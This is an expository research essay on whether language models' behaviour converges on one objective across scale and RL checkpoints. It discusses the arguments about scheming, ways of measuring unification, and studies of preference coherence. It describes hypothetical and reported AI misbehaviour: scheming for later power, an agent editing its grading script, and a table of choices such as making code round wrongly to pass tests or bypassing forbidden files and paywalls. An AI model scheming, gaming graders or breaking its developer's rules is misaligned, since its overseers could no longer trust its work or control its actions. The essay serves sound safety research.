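# Tracking Goal Unification Across Model Scale and Reinforcement-Learning Checkpoints

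## Goal unification and the dispute it bears on

Goal unification is a change in which an AI model's behaviour in many contexts comes to depend on one shared objective. Before the change, the model is a heuristic patchwork, a set of context-triggered habits with no shared objective. The difference matters in AI safety because several arguments about dangerous AI behaviour assume that a capable model has a goal that explains its behaviour.

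Two AI agents that do office work could behave alike and earn the same scores throughout training, but for different reasons. One has learned a separate habit for each kind of task: it makes the tests pass when it codes, apologises to customers, and keeps summaries to the length that graders liked. The other pursues a single objective in every task, say a high mark from whoever grades the work, and derives the passing tests, the apology and the short summary from that. If someone then gives both an unfamiliar task, with the grading script in a folder that the agent can edit, the first agent has no habit that concerns grading scripts, but the second has a reason to open the file, because changing the script could raise its mark.

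Training scores cannot distinguish these agents. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects motives, makes the more general point that motives that produce identical behavior in training can lead to very different behavior in deployment. To tell the agents apart, researchers have to test them in other settings or examine their internals. To see one condition turn into the other, they have to repeat those checks during training.

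### Models, training and interventions

A language model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The NTIA, a US government agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. The weights stay fixed while a finished model runs. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, for each input, and they change with every word.

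Training usually begins with pretraining, which teaches the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training, on much less data, towards particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a grader assigns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests or another model. Although the training process uses reward to adjust the weights, the model itself may or may not come to aim at reward. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to run the same test on earlier and later versions of one model.

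The activations at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point *x* in a space of many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives sentiment and honesty as examples, and calls the underlying assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It is still a hypothesis, and some concepts may not be represented as directions.

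If *r* is a unit vector in a feature's direction, then *r*ᵀ*x* measures how much of the feature is present in the activation *x*. Steering adds the direction while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what depends on it. For a single feature, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the operation as *x* − *r r*ᵀ*x*, which removes the component along *r* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

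Researchers need such interventions because a concept can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from the presence of information alone. If steering along a direction changes the model's behavior, that is evidence that the direction has a causal role.

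### The goal slot and its critics

The dispute over goals grew out of a dispute over scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers, the counting argument, is that a very wide range of goals would make scheming worthwhile, while the goals that produce good training performance without scheming are much more specific. Other things being equal, training therefore seems more likely to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, applies this argument to the goals of superintelligent systems.

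Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that trained networks should fail to generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Yet trained networks usually do generalise. They think the error is assigning equal probability to each possibility merely because nothing singles one out. A defender could answer that equal probabilities are legitimate for whatever is explanatorily fundamental, and that goals are fundamental but behaviour is not. That answer assumes that the model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals, and that changing the slot's contents smoothly redirects the engine. Carlsmith had described this picture of the mind without endorsing it.

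Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They defend goal reductionism, on which "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, the AI has learned a collection of contextually activated heuristics, which people may or may not find it convenient to sum up as a goal. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", meant to answer anyone who still accepts some counting. Demonstrating goal unification would therefore not by itself rescue the counting argument, since the objection about equal probabilities would remain.

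Belrose and Pope doubt that training builds goal slots mainly because such slots are inefficient, an argument they take from Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). A fully separated agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function, each of which can be swapped out. Planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation, so RL systems commonly learn values or actions directly. An agent built to accept any goal must also keep information that is useless for its present goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for its current tasks. Training towards a few tasks will therefore tend to mix the goal into the rest of the agent. Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit inner objective might not govern what the whole system does.

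The efficiency argument is persuasive against a swappable goal, but a goal can be unified without being swappable. Millidge's example of the more efficient alternative is a policy trained end to end on one reward function, whose knowledge of the world includes only what serves that reward. Such a policy has no separate component where one goal could be replaced with another, but it may still be thoroughly specialised towards one objective. Millidge also treats full separation as one end of a trade-off whose shape at high levels of general capability nobody knows. A model trained on thousands of kinds of task may well fall at a different point on that trade-off from one trained on a few.

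Carlsmith's terms allow for such intermediate cases. In the report's section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, goal-directedness is clean when one can factor a model's cognition into a goal and an engine that pursues it. It is messy when it emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, in which it is hard to say where goals stop and beliefs or skills begin. Carlsmith treats the distinction as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules would work badly in another market. Yet people can also reason their way through an arbitrary new task.

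The human case is also the most natural reply to reductionism. Nobody has found a goal slot in the brain, but people seem to have aims that explain their conduct, and some hide those aims from the employers or voters who chose them for good behaviour. Anyone who argues that AI systems will lack goals because they lack goal slots needs to explain why the same argument does not apply to people. This reply does not show that any given model resembles a person in this respect.

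### Whether training should unify a patchwork

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that ranks possible motives by how much each would cause its own reinforcement, gives a reason to expect unification. Suppose a model with piecemeal habits enters a training environment that none of them cover, but knows which actions would score well there. RL will then strengthen whatever broader motive recommends those actions, and the next new environment will strengthen it again. The essay compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text rather than memorising passages. But it also notes that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a model could score perfectly with one motive for each, without a unified goal.

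Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a possible mechanism in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, an AI that valued emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Ngo also describes an opposing process. If a model that values resources in general is fine-tuned where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. Both processes are conjectures, and the essay includes no measurements of either.

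The two participants in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a published dialogue, agree that difficult research requires some ability to work towards goals, but disagree about whether it requires one goal that holds in every context. One argues that an AI capable of such research must have learned to notice what it does not know, find it out and use it to plan, and that a pattern practised in thousands of contexts will carry over to nearly all others. The other thinks that greater capability consists largely of more memorised computation, so a system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by imitation.

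Several people with close knowledge of the models have sided with the doubters. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, Alex Turner reports finding no good reason to believe that scaling language models will make them pursue a roughly consistent goal across situations. In a January 2026 passage quoted in *On the adolescence of technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex than the idea of a single narrow goal suggests. Amodei was describing the models of early 2026, and later ones have had much more RL.

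### What unification would mean for scheming

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, given that the model is already coherently goal-directed and understands its own situation. Belrose and Pope, who reject goal realism, put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The two figures do not estimate quite the same thing, and part of the gap comes from disagreement over whether models have goals of the required sort.

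A schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it must be ready to stop if the calculation changes. Habits that respond directly to each task would keep producing good behaviour whatever the result of that calculation. Carlsmith therefore tentatively suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than other ways of doing well in training. His example is AlphaStar, a system trained to play StarCraft, which adapts to a variety of opponents but is brittle in other ways. It would have to become much more goal-directed before anyone could suspect it of scheming. Evidence of unification would weaken this objection to scheming arguments, while evidence that models remain patchworks would strengthen it.

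A unified objective can be harmless. A model might do everything for the sake of completing the user's present task honestly, with no interest in what happens afterwards. Besides a unified objective, scheming requires that the model understand its training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode on which training rewards it, and expect good performance now to bring it power later. Ngo says that systematization "isn't necessarily bad", and imagines obedience and human morality merging into a concern for what people would have wanted on reflection.

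Scheming also does not require complete unification. According to the essay on behavioral selection, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemes for values related to animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. The essay says both values may be present in both contexts, but it warns against inferring from scheming that a model has the same long-term goal in every context.

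"Goal unification" could also mean that copies of a model share a goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts the classic schemer, which has "unified motivations", with AIs that seek reward or something close to it, whose separate instances generally share no common goal. A reward-seeker could still use one kind of objective, its own reward, in every context. That would be goal unification in the sense used here, even though two copies of the model would have no shared outcome to work towards.

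### Three predictions

If a model is moving from a patchwork of goals towards a unified objective, its goal-relevant structure should become more localized, more consistent across contexts and more resistant to intervention, though unification doesn't strictly imply any of these changes.

Localization is the degree to which an effect depends on few components or directions in a network. If choices in coding, customer service and research all depend on one objective, some computation must carry that objective into each, and altering it should redirect them all. If the model instead has a patchwork of separate habits, changing the coding habit leaves the others as they were. The relevant parts are those whose alteration changes *which* outcome the model pursues, not just how well it performs. Without that restriction, the test couldn't distinguish a shared objective from a shared ability such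 as grammar, since damage to the model's grasp of grammar also affects every task.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a small agent that learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, through RL and without a built-in planner. The researchers identified internal representations of the agent's planned moves and edited them to force a different route. The edits succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 30 per cent for edits based on randomly initialised probes. Edits to redirect a box's planned path succeeded less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. The representations emerged during training at the same time as planning-like behaviour. However, these are plans within one game, and the experiment did not test whether several objectives had merged into one.

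A unified objective can also be spread through the network. Ngo expects a model's values to be entangled with the concepts it uses to understand the world, and Millidge describes an end-to-end policy whose reward function is built into everything it computes. Failing to find an objective in one compact location is therefore weak evidence that the model's goals are a patchwork.

Cross-context consistency is the degree to which one objective predicts choices in settings that differ in wording, task and stakes. It should rise under unification because the same objective influences each choice. However, separate habits can produce the same consistency if a single grader shaped them all. A unified agent can also look inconsistent. For example, an agent that seeks high marks may be careful only when it believes someone will check its work. Finally, a reductionist can accept any amount of consistency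 as a pattern that talk of goals happens to summarise well, so this prediction bears on realism only in combination with evidence about internal causes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse in a maze without cheese has no best route, so its wandering is indistinguishable from a search for cheese. Even when there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, its goal might be that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise finds no established method for attributing goals, and combines behavioural tests with internal ones. A researcher studying unification can avoid part of the problem by fixing one description of the goal in advance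 and testing whether its fit improves between checkpoints. However, the researcher still has to choose the description, and a different choice might show a different trend.

An agent with one objective may resist intervention because it can reach that objective by several routes. If a researcher suppresses one habit, or steers the model off course midway through a task, the objective still favours actions that lead back towards it. A patchwork of separate habits has no shared objective to make up for the lost habit. But networks can also compensate for damage for reasons unrelated to goals, and a model whose choices have become less random will be harder to push off course too.

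This prediction is also in tension with localization. An objective stored in one place should be easy to disrupt there, however well the model recovers from interference elsewhere. In the extreme case of a goal slot, a small change to the slot's contents would redirect the whole system, so the most cleanly unified model would be the easiest to retrain. Resistance is therefore evidence of unification mainly when the intervention disrupts a particular habit or route and leaves the candidate objective unchanged.

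## Choosing the models, checkpoints and candidate goals to compare

All three predictions are about change, so testing them takes several versions of a model. These can be models of different sizes from one family or checkpoints from one training run. Comparing sizes can show whether larger models tend to be more unified, while comparing checkpoints can show when in training a change happened.

### Model size and training time

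The small and large models in a family usually differ in more than size. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published almost everything about how it made them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model with 7 billion weights (7B) was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the 32B model on 5.5 trillion, because the team cut its schedule short. The larger model also had twice the peak learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, twice as much text per update, and twice as much training on long documents. Ai2 then trained the reasoning versions of the two sizes on separate post-training datasets. If the 32B model were more unified than the 7B, any of these differences could be the reason.

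The stage of training can matter as much as size. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for several sizes and stages of OLMo 2, the previous generation, on one benchmark of how-to instructions. The 7B model scored 10.4 at the end of pretraining and 22.3 after midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, while the 1B model went from 1.6 to 6.4. A comparison of sizes should therefore use models at the same stage.

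Checkpoints from one run have the same architecture and number of weights, which is why *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them. The data and the grader usually stay the same within a stage but change between stages. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step and which many people credit to RL. After pretraining, Olmo 3 7B used it only 0.04 times per thousand tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 in midtraining, when Ai2 added examples of step-by-step thinking to the data. RL on the base model then raised it to a peak of 17.0. Someone who started with the RL checkpoints would have seen this last rise but missed that the habit began in midtraining. The same could happen with a goal, so a series of checkpoints should start before RL.

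*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports another early change, in repeated games of cooperation between copies of a model. Letting the copies see forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, about 8 points after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and about 11 points after later training on preferences or rewards.

Checkpoints of one run are not independent samples. Step 500 starts from the weights of step 499, so an accident early in the run can affect everything after it. Steadily rising consistency across twenty checkpoints is good evidence that this run changed, but weak evidence that RL generally has that effect. In the study by Kou and colleagues, a different RL recipe starting from the same base model did not make the model use the word "wait" more often.

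### Which checkpoints exist

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that companies commonly release only the finished model and keep the base and intermediate checkpoints confidential. Outsiders therefore can't run this kind of study on most of the strongest models, though the models' developers could.

Olmo 3 is probably the best public choice. Ai2 released all its intermediate checkpoints at both sizes, along with 7B models trained with RL directly from the base model on maths, code, instruction following or a mixture. Ai2 announced no new Olmo model between September and November 2026. Marin and Apertus also have openly documented intermediate stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia and six intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, both from older families. Pythia is useful for comparing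 sizes because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order, but it has no RL stage.

More families offer one checkpoint per training stage. Liu and colleagues compared a base, a fine-tuned and a further-trained checkpoint in each of seven families, including SmolLM2, InternLM2 and DeepSeekMath. The last checkpoint was trained with RL in some families and, in others, with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is especially relevant to goal unification because it applies RL in sequence for human preferences, instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. A model could learn a new habit at each stage, or it could come to pursue a high score from the grader in all five.

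Researchers can also fill gaps in the available checkpoints themselves. To study the start of Olmo 3 32B's fine-tuning, cbai-eval-awareness re-ran the first 100 steps and published a checkpoint every 25 steps as *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continued the 7B model's RL for about 1,850 steps on the same data, and also served as a control for a second model trained for the same number of steps with added logic problems. By comparing two such runs, researchers can link a change in the model to one difference in training, which they can't do with a single series of checkpoints.

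Olmo 3's RL mostly covers maths, code, instruction following and chat. A study of agentic RL, in which the model takes many actions and often uses tools, would probably need its own training runs.

### How many checkpoints and how many runs

Comparing only the start and end of RL can hide a reversal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), one behaviour rose early and finished below its starting level. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests every 80 steps over 1,600 steps, which is a reasonable default for RL. In pretraining, change is fastest at the start, so researchers often double the gap between tests each time.

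Checkpoints can also be chosen by reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selected a new checkpoint from each run whenever the reward had risen by a set amount since the last one. This saves effort when studying how behaviour changes as reward rises. It works poorly as the only rule for studying unification, because a model might reorganise its goals while its reward stays level, and the rule would skip that period.

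Nearby checkpoints can also score very differently. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's report on the model behind its inline code suggestions, describes a quick test of 19 editing cases, with another language model marking each answer pass or fail. The team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, then tested more often around promising ones, for instance every 10 steps. In the two runs that produced the released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints, and scores in other runs varied more.

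Some of that movement may come from the small test. If a checkpoint had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each case, its score would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a 16 and a 19 could come from equally good checkpoints. Microsoft released steps 690 and 590, which had the top scores in their runs. That makes sense for a product, but the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, which would look like a trend in a study of change over time. Microsoft also did 173 RL training runs in the first phase of the project and 35 in the second, so the released models come from selected runs as well as selected steps. Researchers doing a longitudinal study should choose checkpoints before scoring them and average the results over neighbouring checkpoints.

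Averaging neighbours does not replace repeating the training. Suppose researchers train *R* runs with different random seeds, average *K* neighbouring checkpoints in each, and collect *N* answers from each checkpoint. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(checkpoint)/(*RK*) + σ²(answer)/(*RKN*).

With only one run, adding checkpoints and answers does not shrink the first term. (Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble one another, so extra ones help less than the formula implies.) Kou and colleagues accordingly note that the open series they use come from single training runs, and that their error bars cover only the variation from sampling answers.

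*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* uses three seeds per environment. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, trains each configuration once and repeats only the evaluation. Cost is an obvious reason, since every training step involved 592 attempts at tasks of up to 50 actions each. Even three seeds are not many. If a score were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would rise in all of three runs one time in eight, and in all of five runs one time in 32. An affordable compromise is to look for a trend in a large published run, then test for it in several smaller runs.

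### Keeping the test the same

Each checkpoint should get the same questions, instructions, tools, sampling settings and judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which compares training stages in three open model families, also specifies the exact file version of every checkpoint. Training reward can't be used to compare checkpoints, because developers change the grader. In Microsoft's project, the average reward fell from 0.822 to 0.602 between phases, when the team changed the mix of tasks and made the grader stricter about incomplete suggestions.

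A comparison can be biased even when every checkpoint gets the same prompt. Kou and colleagues found that Olmo 3 after RL wrote "wait" 17.1 times per thousand tokens on one set of maths problems, but 0.22 times on another benchmark whose standard prompt includes worked examples. Researchers should therefore choose several wordings in advance and use all of them at every checkpoint. They should also check the effect of tools, as the vision study did when it ran every checkpoint with and without its image-cropping tool to separate what the model had learned from what the tool added.

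Agent checkpoints are also hard to compare because they act differently and so end up in different situations. In the cooperation games, changing the checkpoint also changed its partners and the history they produced together. Liu and colleagues therefore ran separate tests in which every checkpoint saw the same record of past rounds and chose what to do next. The same method would work for a coding agent, where researchers could stop a recorded task halfway and ask each checkpoint for the next action.

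### Stating the candidate goal and its rivals

A study's candidate goal is the objective that researchers choose in advance and then test for growth. Three obvious candidates for a language model are completing the user's task, pleasing the grader and following the developer's rules. The test has to use situations in which these goals would lead to different actions.

| Situation | Completing the user's task | Pleasing the grader | Following the developer's rules |
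|---|---|---|---|
| A payment program has a bug. The tests pass only if it rounds wrongly, and the real fix is in a file that the rules put off limits. | Edits the file and fixes the bug | Makes the program round wrongly | Leaves the file alone and reports the problem |
| A shop owes a customer a refund above the agent's limit. The grader scores only politeness. | Pays the refund | Apologises warmly and closes the case | Passes the case to a person |
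| A user wants a summary of research. The key paper is behind a paywall that the rules forbid bypassing, and the grader counts citations. | Gets round the paywall | Adds marginal citations | Says which paper is missing |

The remaining hypothesis is that the model has no shared objective. It might try to satisfy the grader in code, where tests supplied most of its reward, and follow the rules in customer service. Its choices in two of these situations would then be of little help in predicting its choice in the third. If later checkpoints move towards the same column in every row, that is evidence for unification. If each row becomes more predictable but settles in a different column, the model has become more consistent within each situation but still has no shared objective.

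These comparisons are fair only if the model has the relevant information. A model whose goal is to please its grader can't act on that goal without information about what the grader scores, so the prompt should include this information, in the same words at each checkpoint. Candidate goals can also overlap. For example, a developer's rules may include helping the user, in which case the study has to specify which rule takes priority.

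Researchers should also write down each candidate's predictions before testing. Kou and colleagues fixed their predictions before their main run, and registered one of their larger RL runs as a replication before starting it. If an unlisted goal seems to fit better, researchers can add it as a candidate in the next study and test it on new data.

### One checkpoint in detail: GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

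*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* carefully measures one candidate goal at a single checkpoint. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and the goal was to reach a marked square in a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The researchers found the best routes with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and counted how many of the model's moves were optimal.

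The share fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. These results are consistent with a model that has the goal of reaching the square but performs worse on harder grids.

The model also handled a necessary intermediate step, fetching the key to a locked door and reaching the goal in every attempt. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another layout, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. Its success rate there was 71.4 per cent, against 75.5 per cent in the same grid without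 a key. The researchers suspect an association from training, since collecting keys usually helps in games. If so, this is a small example of a habit from training interfering with pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

To test whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid, the researchers trained probes, small networks that try to read information from activations. One probe reconstructed the grid with about 70 per cent accuracy, locating the model and the goal roughly but often missing walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so some errors would be optimal even on an unrelated wrong map. The real grid also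 predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Using activations from before reasoning, it got all five of the first moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent by chance. So the activations contain some information about plans, but the evidence that the model uses it is weaker. The researchers could change the model's moves by swapping in activations from a different grid, but only if they did so in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text.

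A longitudinal study would repeat all this at each checkpoint with the same grids, probably on Olmo 3, since OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B only as a finished model. The layout with two equal routes would be the most useful. Better navigation alone wouldn't make a model prefer either route, so if the key attracts the model less at later checkpoints, the prompt's goal has probably become stronger relative to the habit. In the other layouts, the study would have to match checkpoints on capability. The probes need more care, because training can change how a model stores a map as well as how good the map is. A probe kept from an early checkpoint may fail later even if the model still has the map, while training a new probe for each checkpoint may hide a change in how the map is stored. Using both would help to tell these cases apart.

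## Testing whether choices fit one set of preferences

Researchers can also look for unification without naming a candidate goal first. They collect many of a model's choices and check whether one set of preferences fits them all. A model with conflicting habits may prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, and no ranking of the three fits those choices. If a ranking fits, researchers can express it as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the model prefers.

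### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. In each prompt, they gave the model two of these as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer.

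Models sometimes favour one answer letter regardless of which outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pooled the answers. A model that always answers A then appears to choose each outcome half the time, so the procedure treats it as indifferent. They defend this interpretation by reporting that utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted unseen choices better.

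Testing all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes would take a lot of computation, so the researchers began with a random selection of pairs and fitted rough utilities. They then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and they refitted the utilities after each batch.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome *o* follows a normal distribution with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

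P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

The fitted utilities predict which outcome in a pair the model will choose more often. Held-out accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct, counting only pairs not used in the fitting. The cycle rate is the probability that the model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

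For example, suppose a model chooses 20 times between each pair of outcomes. It picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 17 times (85 per cent), and the kayak over a job as a fry cook 14 times (70 per cent). Setting every variance to ½ simplifies the arithmetic by making the denominator 1. The inverse of Φ then gives a utility gap of 1.04 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second. If the fry cook job has utility 0, the kayak has 0.52 and the fall in poverty has 1.56. The formula predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the job with probability Φ(1.56), or 94 per cent, about 19 times in 20.

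If the model actually picks the job 15 times in 20, its majority choices form a cycle, and no three numbers can fit them. But even when the fit is perfect, drawing one answer per pair at the probabilities above gives a cycle about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model that answers at random. If the model's choices were less random, that 8 per cent would fall even if the ranking stayed the same.

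In a 2025 paper, Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, all released by the end of 2024. The strongest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Held-out accuracy rose steadily with scale, and the cycle rate fell to below 1 per cent in the largest models. For the cycle results, they ordered the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The models came from several developers, so differences in post-training could explain part of the trend.

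### What a good fit leaves open

A model could pass this test with a simple habit, such as scoring each description by how pleasant it sounds and picking the one with the higher score. Its choices would be transitive because it scores each option separately, and a utility function would predict them well. But the habit might not affect how the model writes code or handles a refund.

One of the paper's results gives this worry some empirical support. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Models that learned from the same text which events people regard as good would show this pattern whether or not they pursued those events.

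GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept similar utilities when the researchers asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. But in each variation the models still chose between the same described outcomes. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities transfer between formats, although the models were still stating a preference.

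### Consistent rankings with inconsistent amounts

A model's choices can form a consistent ranking even when the strengths of its preferences are inconsistent. If the model in the three-outcome example chose the fall in poverty over the fry cook job only 12 times in 20, its majority choices would still form a ranking, and a test of held-out accuracy would count the prediction as correct. But the first two comparisons implied a rate of 94 per cent rather than 60 per cent, and no choice of variances would remove that mismatch.

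Economists call the order of preferences ordinal and their strength cardinal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, tested cardinal consistency in six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). Each prompt described what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In some prompts, the model had to estimate the most the person would pay for one item. In others, it saw two priced offers and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

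If all of a model's answers come from one utility function in dollars, an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, and the maximum prices the model gives must agree with its direct comparisons of offers. Suppose a model gives $200 as the most someone would pay for a room with a sea view and $150 for one facing the courtyard. If both cost $140, the first offer is worth $50 more. If the model puts the difference at $20 when asked to compare the offers directly, both answers favour the sea view, but no single set of dollar values fits them.

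Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers, which reduced the scatter between attempts. Measures of error-incoherence separate this scatter from consistent mistakes. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description of a person's wishes, and gave every item the value that best fitted the answers. Even with these values, five of the six models were inconsistent beyond sampling noise in all nine groups. Qwen 3.6 27B showed such inconsistency in only four, but its average error on hotels was the largest, so its answers were probably noisier and its inconsistencies harder to detect.

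The remaining error averaged 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Direct comparisons of two offers disagreed with the separate valuations in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. But the two methods gave clearly opposite preferences in only 2 to 12.5 per cent of cases, so the direction of a preference was much more stable than its size.

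These were judgments about another person's willingness to pay, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are equally inconsistent. People's stated prices also depend on how they are asked, and Ford and colleagues didn't compare the models with people. Mazeika and colleagues tested models' own preferences by comparing the utility of a gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models.

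Cardinal consistency matters for unification because an agent with one objective often has to choose between a likely small gain and an unlikely large one, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to make that choice. On present evidence, whether a model ranks outcomes consistently is a poor guide to whether it is consistent in how strongly it prefers each outcome to the others.

### Choices that the model has to act on

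Stated preferences are what someone reports when asked, while researchers infer revealed preferences from choices that have consequences for the chooser. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, since the models' choices had no consequences for them.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers carry out the options they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. The 900 pairs came from 200 questions, most from Quora. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and began work. These 720 pairs came from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models beforehand.

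On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Wang and colleagues counted the raw choices, so a habit of picking the first option could create cycles. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured whichever professional task came first by odds of 257 to 1. When the researchers excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation on Quora weakened only to −0.60. On GDPval, it was −0.25 across the remaining 13 models, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

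Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices that depend on an option's position are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for measuring coherence, but a study of unification should report both the filtered and unfiltered results, since a model can stop favoring the first option without acquiring a shared objective.

A third experiment offered a short and a long version of the same job. With lengths matched across jobs, models chose the short version more often for dull jobs, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Among nine models that always reason before answering, this difference was larger in more capable models (a correlation of 0.83). The pattern covers several kinds of work, so it is better evidence of a general preference than a ranking of questions. Other preferences depended more on the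 setting. Models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest among the occupations, but on Quora questions they preferred explaining concepts to answering questions related to coding.

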